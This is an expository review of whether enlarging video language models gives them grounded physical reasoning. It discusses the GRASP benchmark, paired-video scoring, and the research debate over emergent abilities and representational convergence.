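# Does Making Multimodal Language Models Larger Give Them Grounded Physical Reasoning?

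## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A video language model is a computer program that takes a video and a written question and produces a written answer. Researchers disagree about whether making these models larger is enough to teach them how ordinary objects behave.

*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) showed models many simulated clips of possible and impossible events. In a typical clip, a ball rolls behind a screen with a solid barrier in its path, and a moment later it is on the far side of the barrier. This is impossible because the ball would have to pass through the barrier or jump past it. After each clip, the models had to answer yes or no to whether the ball's path was plausible, given how things move on earth. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while people were right about 80% of the time.

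Jassim and colleagues suggested that "an increase in model size alone" might produce the missing abilities. Stated generally, the size-alone hypothesis is that adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) is enough to produce physical reasoning and grounding (the connection between words and what they are about), without changing the kind of data, training task or design.

### How a video language model works

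A ten-second GRASP clip contains 500 frames, and a model usually receives only a few of them. The open model that *Molmo2* (2026) describes takes two frames per second, or about twenty from the clip. Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, sampled one frame per second when they tested newer models on GRASP, or ten per clip. This may not matter much for the ball and the barrier, since one frame from before and one from after are enough to show what happened. It could matter a great deal for a ball that bounces off a wall at a slightly wrong angle. If the moment that shows the error falls between two sampled frames, a larger model can't recover it.

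A network called a vision encoder divides each sampled frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projection layer, usually a small network, converts these lists into the form that the language model takes as input. The language model takes the converted lists and the words of the question, and produces its answer piece by piece.

The language model has already learned from a huge quantity of text before developers attach an encoder to it. Ballout and colleagues report that developers of the models they tested usually train the connecting layer first, mostly with the encoder and language model held fixed, and then adjust the whole system on images paired with text and on questions about pictures. What such a model has learned about how objects fall and collide may therefore come from text rather than from watching them.

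A parameter is, roughly, the strength of one connection between two units in a network. Training adjusts these strengths little by little until the network does its task well. It typically does this by capturing statistical patterns in the data (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). A layer that connects each of 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others has a million parameters, and a "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

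A larger multimodal model is often not larger in every part. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Across that family, the total grows more than a hundredfold, but the vision encoder, which processes the images, grows by only a third, from 300 million parameters to 400 million. Nearly all the growth is in the language model. The largest model also uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one piece of text or image. "Size" here means the total parameter count, but two models with the same total can differ in how those parameters are divided between vision and language, and in how many are used at a time.

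### Three things people mean by grounding

People in this debate use "grounding" to mean at least three different things, and a model could achieve one without the others.

One kind of grounding is matching words to what is seen. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, Trott explains that a text-only model learns that "apple" turns up near "red" and "delicious", while a vision-language model also learns which images someone might describe as containing an apple. This kind of grounding comes in degrees, and a model can have more of it for colours than for spatial relations. Trott reports a test of early models, all under a billion parameters, that had to choose the right caption for pictures such as a mug on, under or beside a table. The best model chose correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a similar task about colours, the models made no mistakes.

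Another is having internal states that are about things in the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call referential grounding. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and so does a map of Paris. The question is whether the numbers inside a language model are about balls and barriers in a similar way, or get their meaning only from the people who read the output. A good score on a video quiz doesn't settle this. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model trained on text alone could have referential grounding, and that a model also trained on images might not.

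The remaining sense is being able to act on words, such as following the instruction "put the mug under the table" by moving the mug and registering whether it ended up there. Most vision-language models do not do this. Trott points out that they are passive, learning to associate text with images without exploring an environment or seeking anything out.

Common definitions of grounding do not separate perception from action. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) follows the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in treating symbol grounding as the problem of how words acquire meaning by connecting to "perceptual or sensorimotor experiences". A video language model has something like perceptual experience but no motor experience, so whether it can meet this definition depends on the "or". Video benchmarks measure matching, so a larger model's higher score is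 evidence about matching. Conclusions about reference or action need a further argument.

### Intuitive physics and textbook physics

Intuitive physics consists of the everyday expectations, held without any need for equations, that objects persist when hidden, fall when nothing supports them, and don't pass through each other. Textbook physics relies on equations, and recent models are very good at it.

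Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave undergraduate problems to models released up to late 2025 and marked the answers by hand. ChatGPT-5.1 averaged 98.7% in classical mechanics, 98.0% in electromagnetism and 100% in quantum mechanics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got full marks in mechanics. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks in mechanics and electromagnetism on a separate set of problems that required reading a diagram, so the models' success was not limited to manipulating symbols. The remaining trouble was with spatial reasoning, as models still sometimes failed to work out which way an induced current flows, which requires the right-hand rule.

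Lower published scores in textbook physics may understate what models can do. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 152 supposed model errors on three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations. The physicists attributed four to the model and the rest to flawed questions, wrong reference answers, or graders that rejected a correct answer in an unfamiliar form.

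But high marks in mechanics don't show whether a model can reason about a video of a ball and a screen. A textbook problem identifies the objects that matter and gives the masses, angles and forces. With the video, the model first has to work out the relevant event from the frames. Newer models than those in the undergraduate study still have room for improvement on tasks of this kind. In *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark on the physical plausibility of robot videos, GPT-6 Astra agreed with human ratings 67% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71%. The ratings follow a rubric covering several aspects of a video, so 50% is not the right baseline for these scores.

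### Violation-of-expectation tests

The standard way to test intuitive physics comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions. The researcher shows a possible event and an impossible one and looks for signs of surprise. In *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events*, infants watched a familiarisation scene twice and then saw a possible and an impossible outcome. Each outcome ended in a ten-second frozen picture, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked at it. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible outcome. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that the reason is still disputed. Infants may have expectations about objects, or something simpler in the display may hold their gaze.

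Researchers have applied the method to machines in two ways. The first uses models that predict what comes next in a video, where the size of the prediction error can serve as a measure of surprise. If the error is larger for the impossible clip than for the matching possible one, the model has distinguished them. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that the error may be high in an irrelevant part of the picture, and proposes counting it only where and when the violation becomes visible.

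Researchers can ask a video language model the question in words, as Jassim and colleagues did. But unlike an infant's gaze, a model's "yes" depends on language, which makes it harder to interpret. A model that accepts the ball's impossible motion may have missed the event in the frames, may have no expectation that barriers stop balls, or may hold the relevant information internally but fail to use it in the answer.

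With either method, the videos need careful matching, or a model could pass by picking up on an incidental detail of the scene. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries straight on. The video is physically possible if the ball changes course with the brick there or carries straight on without it, and impossible otherwise. A model therefore needs to use both the brick and the ball's path, since neither alone indicates the right answer.

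### Chance level and both-correct accuracy

Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of possible and impossible videos it is 50%.

Suppose a model answers "plausible" for every video in ten matched pairs. It is right about all ten possible videos and wrong about all ten impossible ones, so its accuracy on single videos is 50%. That score could be mistaken for partial success, although the model has not distinguished the two videos in any pair. Both-correct accuracy counts a pair only if the model answers both videos correctly, so the same model scores zero. Random guessing would also score about 50% on single videos, but it would get both videos in a pair right a quarter of the time (½ × ½), so chance level for both-correct accuracy is 25%.

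The two measures can differ even for a model that does somewhat better than the coin. Suppose it gets twelve of the twenty videos right, or 60%. If the eight errors fall in eight different pairs, only two pairs are fully correct and both-correct accuracy is 20%, worse than the coin. If the errors fill four pairs, six are fully correct and both-correct accuracy is 60%, although the single-video score is the same in both cases.

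Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025), in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, scored models this way on pairs of near-identical videos with the same question and opposite answers. People scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%, while guessing would score 25%. Pairing doesn't remove every doubt about how a model got its answers. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends further checks, such as asking the question with no video, a single frame, or shuffled frames, because a model that scores just as well under these conditions was not using what was removed.

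A model can also score above chance and still perform poorly. The intuitive-physics part of GRASP has 4,096 videos. With that many, random guessing would typically score within one percentage point of 50%, so a score of 53% would almost certainly not be luck, but the model would still be getting nearly half the answers wrong.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

"Larger models will learn physics" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

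The most modest reading of the claim is that scores rise with size. A family of models in which the larger members beat the smaller ones on the same test by more than noise would support it. Flat scores would count against it, as would a large model that does worse than a smaller one in the same family. Even a rise from 51% to 54% over a hundredfold increase in parameters would be enough to confirm this reading, though the model would understand the ball and the barrier little better than before.

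A bolder reading is that an ability appears once models reach some size. This predicts that smaller models will be at chance on both-correct accuracy and larger ones well above it, across several kinds of event. A gradual rise in scores would not show that an ability had appeared. If every model stays at chance up to the largest anyone has tested, that counts against the reading but can't refute it, because a defender can always ask for a bigger model. Jassim and colleagues made the idea more specific by noting that text-based models already had hundreds of billions of parameters, while the video models were at least ten times smaller. If a video language model as large as those text models still scored at chance, the prediction, roughly as they framed it, would have failed.

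Strictly, the size-alone hypothesis is the causal claim that increasing a model's size is enough to give it grounded physical reasoning. A rising trend or a sudden jump in performance can't establish this if other things changed along with the parameter count, as they usually do. Even within the Qwen3-VL family, the smaller and larger models use different vision encoders. The hypothesis would be well supported if one design were trained at several sizes on the same data and task, and only the large versions passed.

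Evidence against the claim that size alone is enough could come from two models of equal size, one passing a test of physical reasoning and the other failing because their training differed. It could also come from a model with a different training task that passes where much larger language models fail. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) suggests this second possibility, using a model that predicts hidden parts of videos in a learned representation. Size could still matter in either case, since a better training task might need a large network to work well.

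## The case that larger models will learn physics and grounding

The case for larger models began with text-only models, where increasing size has a good record. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and many people expected the extra size to bring diminishing returns. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern took the results as a sign that networks keep gaining new abilities as they are trained with more data and computing power. On this view, the abilities emerge without anyone designing them, because having them is the easiest way for a large network to do well on so much varied material.

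Applied to physical reasoning, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. As models grow, their prediction error falls smoothly.
2. To keep lowering its error on data about the world, a model has to model the world.
3. Larger models have acquired abilities before that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones.
4. So large enough models should acquire physical reasoning too.

### The premises

A language model learns by guessing the next token, a word or part of a word. Its error, or loss, is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) reports that across vision, language and audio, loss on new material falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent between −0.07 and −0.35. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by between about 15% and 55%, depending on the exponent.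 Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that the trend for text holds over more than seven orders of magnitude.

This is good evidence for the first premise, but computation here combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data, so the trend describes models that were both larger and trained on more data. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, adds that smooth improvement became visible only once researchers had a suitable training objective and the engineering to train at scale. The trend in text therefore doesn't guarantee a similar one in video.

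Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, is a well-known defender of the second premise. In a 2023 interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote, he said that a model can only predict the next token well if it has grasped "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The idea, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis, is that a network can't store every sentence it sees, so it does better by storing something shorter that accounts for many of them. For example, it can predict thousands of stories about dropped cups more easily by learning that unsupported things fall than by remembering each story.

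The argument is plausible for text about cups, but less clearly true of a video language model, which mostly learns to predict words about a video, not the video itself. The caption "A ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side" fits a possible clip, but it also fits an impossible one in which a barrier behind the screen should have stopped the ball. A model could keep getting better at captions like this without ever detecting whether there was a barrier.

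An older sceptical essay about text models, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning but would stay weak at the reasoning itself, relative to their other abilities. That prediction has held up poorly, since recent models come close to full marks in undergraduate mechanics. But developers had also changed a great deal besides size by then.

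The main source for the third premise is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climb well above it. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until it reached 13 billion parameters. Another example, which comes close to grounding, requires the model to map concepts such as compass directions onto a small grid world written out in text. Only the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did better than chance.

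Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the most useful example for defenders of scale. GPT-3 failed it even at full size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major design changes they had proposed. Anyone who had concluded from GPT-3's failure that this ability needed a different kind of training would have been wrong. Someone who concludes the same about physical reasoning needs to explain why physical reasoning is different.

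In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei inferred from cases like these that further scaling would unlock more abilities. But Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while two larger models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. They suggest better data and differences in design as possible reasons. They also acknowledge that some abilities may never emerge, particularly on tasks very unlike anything in the training data.

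Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims that people conflate as the "scaling hypothesis". The weak scaling hypothesis is the first premise, that loss falls as a power of computation. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. The size-alone hypothesis is more demanding than either, since under both, the training data can grow along with the model. Sutskever no longer expects scaling to dominate. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow.

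### What GRASP tested

Jassim and colleagues designed GRASP to test whether grounding and intuitive physics had emerged in video language models. They made the clips in Unity, a video-game engine, and divided the benchmark into two levels, reasoning that a model can't judge an event it can't perceive.

Level 1 tests whether a model can match words to simple scenes, using six tests of 128 clips each. The model has to identify a cube or a sphere, the colour of a ball, whether a ball is moving, which of four directions it is rolling in, which side of a barrier it is on, and the order of a row of objects. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions in all six tests ("The ball on the table is red. Is this true?") and open questions in four ("Which direction is the ball rolling?").

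Level 2 covers intuitive physics. Its 16 tests come from experiments in developmental psychology, and each has 128 possible and 128 impossible clips. The tests cover eight principles, including that objects persist while hidden, keep their size, shape and colour, and move when something hits them. In some tests a screen hides the physically impossible moment, so a model has to use more than one frame to judge the clip. Colours, textures, camera angles and speeds vary randomly between clips.

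The researchers tested seven model versions: Video-LLaMA and PandaGPT at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Video-LLaMA2, VTimeLLM and Video-ChatGPT at 7 billion. On the yes-or-no questions of Level 1, nearly every score was around 50%, and PandaGPT and VTimeLLM answered "yes" regardless of the test. The models showed more ability on open questions. All seven versions named the ball's colour correctly at least 70% of the time, against 25% for guessing, but none could reliably say which way a ball was rolling or which side of the barrier it was on.

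Asking the open question before the yes-or-no question raised the larger PandaGPT's score on shape from 50.0% to 80.9%. Some of the Level 1 failures therefore came from how the model handled the question, since the visual information was available to it.

GRASP also contains a small comparison of sizes. These are the scores on the open questions for the two systems that the researchers tested at both sizes, in per cent:

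| Open question | Guessing | Video-LLaMA 7B | Video-LLaMA 13B | PandaGPT 7B | PandaGPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 50 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 49.2 | 14.8 |
| Colour | 25 | 93.2 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Direction | 25 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 25.0 |
| Position | 50 | 28.9 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

The larger Video-LLaMA did worse than the smaller one on three of the four questions, and PandaGPT's results were split evenly. Scores far below chance mostly come from answers that the researchers couldn't parse and so counted as wrong. PandaGPT's rise from 0 to 50% on position is probably due more to how it phrased its answers than to better perception. Doubling a model's size is also a modest increase by the standards of this debate, so the table doesn't support the hypothesis, but it is only weak evidence against it.

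Changing the prompt made no difference on Level 2, where every version scored at chance or below. Video-LLaMA fell well below chance, again because of answers the researchers couldn't parse. The human score of about 80% comes from 120 people recruited online, who each judged 16 clips, one from each test. Three people judged each clip, and the majority answer counted. People had particular trouble with one test, in which a ball bounces off at the wrong angle.

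Jassim and colleagues weren't surprised that the models failed Level 2, given the Level 1 results. If a model can't identify which side of a barrier a ball is on, Level 2 doesn't really test whether it has learned that barriers stop balls. They also note that the simulated clips look unlike the real-world videos the models were trained on. The Level 2 failure may therefore come from poor visual perception rather than a lack of physical knowledge.

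### From written descriptions to size

To see whether the video was the problem, Jassim and colleagues replaced it with written descriptions of the same events. Of the models they had tested, only Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaMA2 could take text without video, and they added GPT-4 for comparison. On the yes-or-no question, Video-LLaMA scored 49.8% with 7 billion parameters and 53.7% with 13 billion. Video-LLaMA2 scored 51.9%, and GPT-4 scored 75.0%.

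Poor vision can't explain these results for the Video-LLaMA models, since they were given no visual input. Their language models did little better than guessing even when the event was described in words. The researchers took GPT-4's clear lead, together with the much greater size of text-only models, as support for their suggestion that size alone "might" be enough.

The hedge is appropriate because GPT-4's score is weak evidence that size made the difference. GPT-4 differed from Video-LLaMA in its training data and training methods as well as in size, and OpenAI didn't disclose its parameter count on release. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a GPT-4 the same size as Video-LLaMA would still have scored higher because it was trained on far more and better text.

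Only the comparison between the two Video-LLaMAs comes close to isolating size in this test, and the larger model scored 3.9 points higher. Video-LLaMA2, which has 7 billion parameters like the smaller Video-LLaMA but uses a different language model, scored 2.1 points higher than that smaller model. Changing the language model at the same size therefore raised the score about half as much as nearly doubling the size did. Both differences are too small to support firm conclusions.

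The other difficulty is that the test contained no video. A written description spares the model the visual work, and the smaller models had already failed at much of that work in Level 1. GPT-4's 75% is evidence that a model can reason about such events when they are described in writing, but it is little evidence about whether a larger video language model would extract the events from frames.

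A defender of scaling can still argue that most of a video language model is a language model, so a better language model should bring its knowledge of barriers and balls with it. If visual perception also improved, the combined system might work. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on both improvements, and making the language model larger directly helps with only the first.

### Do abilities really appear at a certain size?

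The third premise has drawn the most criticism. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the models. A model may improve steadily while its score stays flat and then rises sharply.

Suppose judging a clip takes five steps: finding the ball, finding the barrier, remembering the barrier once the screen hides it, noticing where the ball reappears, and working out that the ball can't have got there. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all five right with probability *p*⁵.

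| Accuracy on each step | Whole chain right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Accuracy per step rises by 0.20 from the first row to the second and by only 0.15 from the second to the third, yet accuracy on the whole chain rises by 0.25 and then by 0.45. Someone who looked only at the middle column might report that an ability had appeared in the largest model. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their own version of this assumption is false, but they find that it reproduces the published curves quite well.

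Three kinds of evidence suggest that "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, can result from how the models are scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give either full marks or nothing. When researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, it improved steadily with size instead of jumping. They also produced apparent jumps in small vision models, whose accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size, by counting a success only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

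This weakens the hope that physical reasoning will appear suddenly in larger models, since abilities may not appear that way. But it also means that a poor score can hide progress. A model that gets each of the five steps right 60% of the time, and guesses whenever it gets any step wrong, would score about 54% on a yes-or-no test, which is easy to mistake for no ability at all. However, GRASP has enough clips to distinguish that score from chance, and no model reached it on the videos.

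Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that emergence never happens, and some replies to them are strong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistic they used to search for jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result would fall below the statistic's threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks where it finds that discontinuities remain, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

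In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question, every model scored near 25% until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the scoring rule alone can't explain it.

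Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. This supports emergence, but not the idea that size alone produces it, because performance depended on loss and a smaller model could reach the same loss by training on more text. Du and colleagues also cite LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more training text and better filtering.

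Chance also affects whether a model acquires an ability, because training starts from random parameter values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs many times with different starting values. In one experiment, they partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. The results split into two groups. Some runs never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%. A model three times larger reached that level consistently. On this account, a larger model has a better chance of acquiring an ability, and a graph with one run per size can make a gradual change in the odds look like a sudden jump in ability.

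But when Zhao and colleagues raised the share of exam questions above 20%, all 80 runs of the small model reached the same result, so more of the right data had the same effect as more parameters. In a separate experiment on addition, they found that models with a single layer never learned to handle numbers longer than those in their training data, however wide that layer was. Widening the layer added parameters where they didn't help, which may matter for families like Qwen3-VL, where nearly all the growth is in the language model.

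Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what changes inside a model in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Attention determines which earlier tokens a language model draws on to predict the next one. The researchers followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starts at each size. An ability such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, when the model learned to attend to the right earlier tokens. Larger models reached this point sooner on average, and all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes. When the researchers copied the learned attention patterns into a slightly earlier version of the same model, that version gained most of the ability.

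They also found that these patterns were harder to learn when the relevant tokens were few and the context was long. That could matter for video, where a model judging the ball and the barrier has to pick out a few image patches from all those in the sampled frames. Size might well help with this. But on one of their artificial tasks, a different design learned the correct pattern ten times better than the standard one, so size is not the only remedy.

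Some researchers doubt that these abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, the track record of text models is a poor guide to whether a model will learn to follow a ball through a video. The dispute is unresolved, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) gives what seems the fairest verdict so far, that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others.

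### Could the hypothesis fail a test?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue, more basically, that the strong scaling hypothesis isn't falsifiable as it stands. Its supporters don't specify which abilities will emerge or when. They also treat unpredictability as part of what makes an ability emergent, so a surprise counts in favour of the hypothesis but the absence of one doesn't count against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable, since the loss might stop falling as computation grows. But they don't find it very interesting, because people care about loss only insofar as it correlates with ability, and they consider the strong hypothesis the important one.

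They also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Tests of whether great apes understand other minds tend to agree with one another, and there is an evolutionary reason to expect apes to have the ability. There is no such reason to expect it in language models. GRASP raises a similar concern because its tests come from research on infants. If a model passed the tests of solidity but failed those of object permanence, it would be unclear what the solidity tests had measured.

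The best reply is that a vague general hypothesis can have precise instances. On the Word in Context test, for example, one large model failed and a larger one did better than chance. Similarly, for physical reasoning, Jassim and colleagues named the abilities, built the test and measured how well people do, which is much of what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for. But Jassim and colleagues did not specify the size at which a model should succeed, or require that the data and training stay the same.

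The findings of Du and colleagues suggest how to fill part of the gap. A defender could predict that video language models of a given design will score above chance on Level 2 once their loss falls below a stated value, and anyone could train such a model to check. The defender would have to name the value in advance, whereas Du and colleagues read their figure of 2.2 off the results. The loss would also have to be on something relevant, because a low loss on captions may have little to do with how well a model reasons about barriers. But if the loss can be lowered by any means, including more data, this is no longer the size-alone hypothesis.

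Even a precise prediction could be hard to get right. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how closely success on individual exam questions follows computation. For about 90% of the questions in one science test, the log-probability that models assigned to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation. That share fell to 40% when the researchers measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also changed, in ways that are difficult to forecast. Yes-or-no questions about videos are open to the same problem, since a model may assign "no" a higher probability than before but assign "yes" an even higher one.

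A fair test would therefore record the probabilities a model assigns to answers as well as the answers it gives, and use several training runs at each size. If the odds of acquiring an ability rise gradually with size, as Zhao and colleagues found, then one large model that fails GRASP may have failed by chance, but it would be much harder to attribute ten such failures to chance.

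## What text-only models learn, and how video models compare with them in size

Larger video language models are usually larger mainly in their language part, so the case for making them larger depends heavily on how much a language model can learn about the physical world from text. It can learn a surprising amount, but text covers some physical topics much better than others, and a model may still fail to apply what it learned from text to a picture.

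### Directions and colours

A text-only model can easily learn that north is the opposite of south. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether it could also connect such words to positions in a space. They wrote small grids of zeros with a single 1 and labelled each grid by the position of the 1, so a grid with a 1 in the top right corner was labelled "northeast". They put 20 labelled grids in the model's prompt, without training it further, and asked it to label a new one.

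A harder version of the test left some of the words out of the prompt's examples. The prompt might include examples of north and east, and the model had to label grids showing south or west. For colours, the prompt paired 63 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. Most of the names came from one region of the colour space, such as shades of red, and the test colours came from another.

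A model might have memorised all this, since tables of colour codes are common on the web. To check, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, so that east became "north" and west became "south". The relations between the words stayed the same but the memorised answers were now wrong. They also tried assigning the labels at random, which destroyed the relations. These are the scores on withheld words, in per cent:

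| Words | Guessing a relevant word | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-3 (175B) | GPT-3, rotated | GPT-3, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up, top etc. | 16 | 14 | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 13 | 13 | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 0 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated spaces as in the true ones, and much worse with random labels, so it was using the relations between the words and not just recalling codes. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the colour result to suggest that the arrangement of colour terms inside GPT-3 nearly matches their arrangement in RGB space. Still, 30% is low, especially since the scoring counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

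Wei and colleagues list this grid-world test as a case of emergence, but it included no model between the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, and the two had different training data. It therefore can't show where the ability appears, or whether it appears suddenly. The colour errors suggest more gradual improvement. The average distance between a model's answer and the right colour fell from 328 in the smallest GPT-2 to 191 in the largest and 96 in GPT-3, although accuracy hardly changed among the GPT-2 models. Part of that fall occurred because larger models more often named a colour at all, and Patel and Pavlick assigned a large distance to any other answer.

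The grids also give the object's position in text, so, as with GRASP's written descriptions, the model doesn't have to find the object in the frames.

### Do language and vision models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues much more generally that as models get larger and better, their internal representations become more alike, even if one has learned only from text and the other only from images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Text and images are like two shadows of the same world, and a good enough model could infer that world from either one. If so, the paper says, a language model could have "some notion of grounding in the visual domain" without training on any images.

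To measure this, they took captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture, they found the other pictures with the most similar numbers, then did the same for its caption. The alignment score is the average share of these "nearest neighbours" that the two models have in common. For example, a captioned photograph of a lighthouse would raise the score if both models placed it near the same other lighthouses and piers.

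The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it scored, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement, but that is well above the roughly 0.01 that two unrelated models would score with 1,000 pictures and ten neighbours each. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects real differences between the models or strong agreement hidden by noise. They found that more detailed captions raised the score, so some of the gap comes from what short captions omit. They also accept that two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives, such as what a total solar eclipse looks like.

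Critics have since questioned both whether similarity rises with model size and what kind of similarity models share. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), a larger model can get a higher similarity score simply because it is larger. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this, a measure of overall similarity no longer rose with size. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained after the correction, including between language models and models that encode video.

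Even that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it fell by a factor of up to fifty as the number of pictures grew, while agreement between two models of the same kind of data fell by at most half. When there are few pictures, the nearest neighbour of a lighthouse is likely to be any building by the sea, so two models can easily agree on it, but when there are many, they have to agree on which other lighthouse resembles it most. This matters for physics because two models could agree on the broad category of a clip without sharing anything that distinguishes a ball stopping at a barrier from a ball passing through it.

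The measurements may also understate alignment. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a single caption is a noisy description of a picture, and this noise lowers the measured alignment. Correcting for it changed both the ranking of the models and the interpretation of the trends with size. So it seems too early to treat any curve of alignment against size as established.

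Factors other than size can also raise alignment. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters that learned by predicting representations instead of the next word. Its alignment score was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger. The smaller model was trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images, which probably helped on a test made of captions. Either the training task or the data could explain its higher score.

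### Visual abilities that come from text

Alignment scores don't show whether a model can use what it has learned. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained language models at five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then attached a vision encoder to each model, gave all the models the same visual training and tested them on 16 image benchmarks.

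This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test the size-alone hypothesis. Scores generally rose with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, but the pattern varied by task. Size mattered more than the amount of text for reading charts and the writing in images. On tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations, the largest models gained most from additional text, while the smaller ones levelled off early.

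Han and colleagues then kept the size at 3 billion parameters and varied the training text. A small amount of text describing scenes and objects was important in preparing the models for vision, but adding more soon stopped helping. Reasoning-heavy text (code, mathematics and academic writing) kept helping until it made up about 75% of the total. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning-heavy text and 15% visual description.

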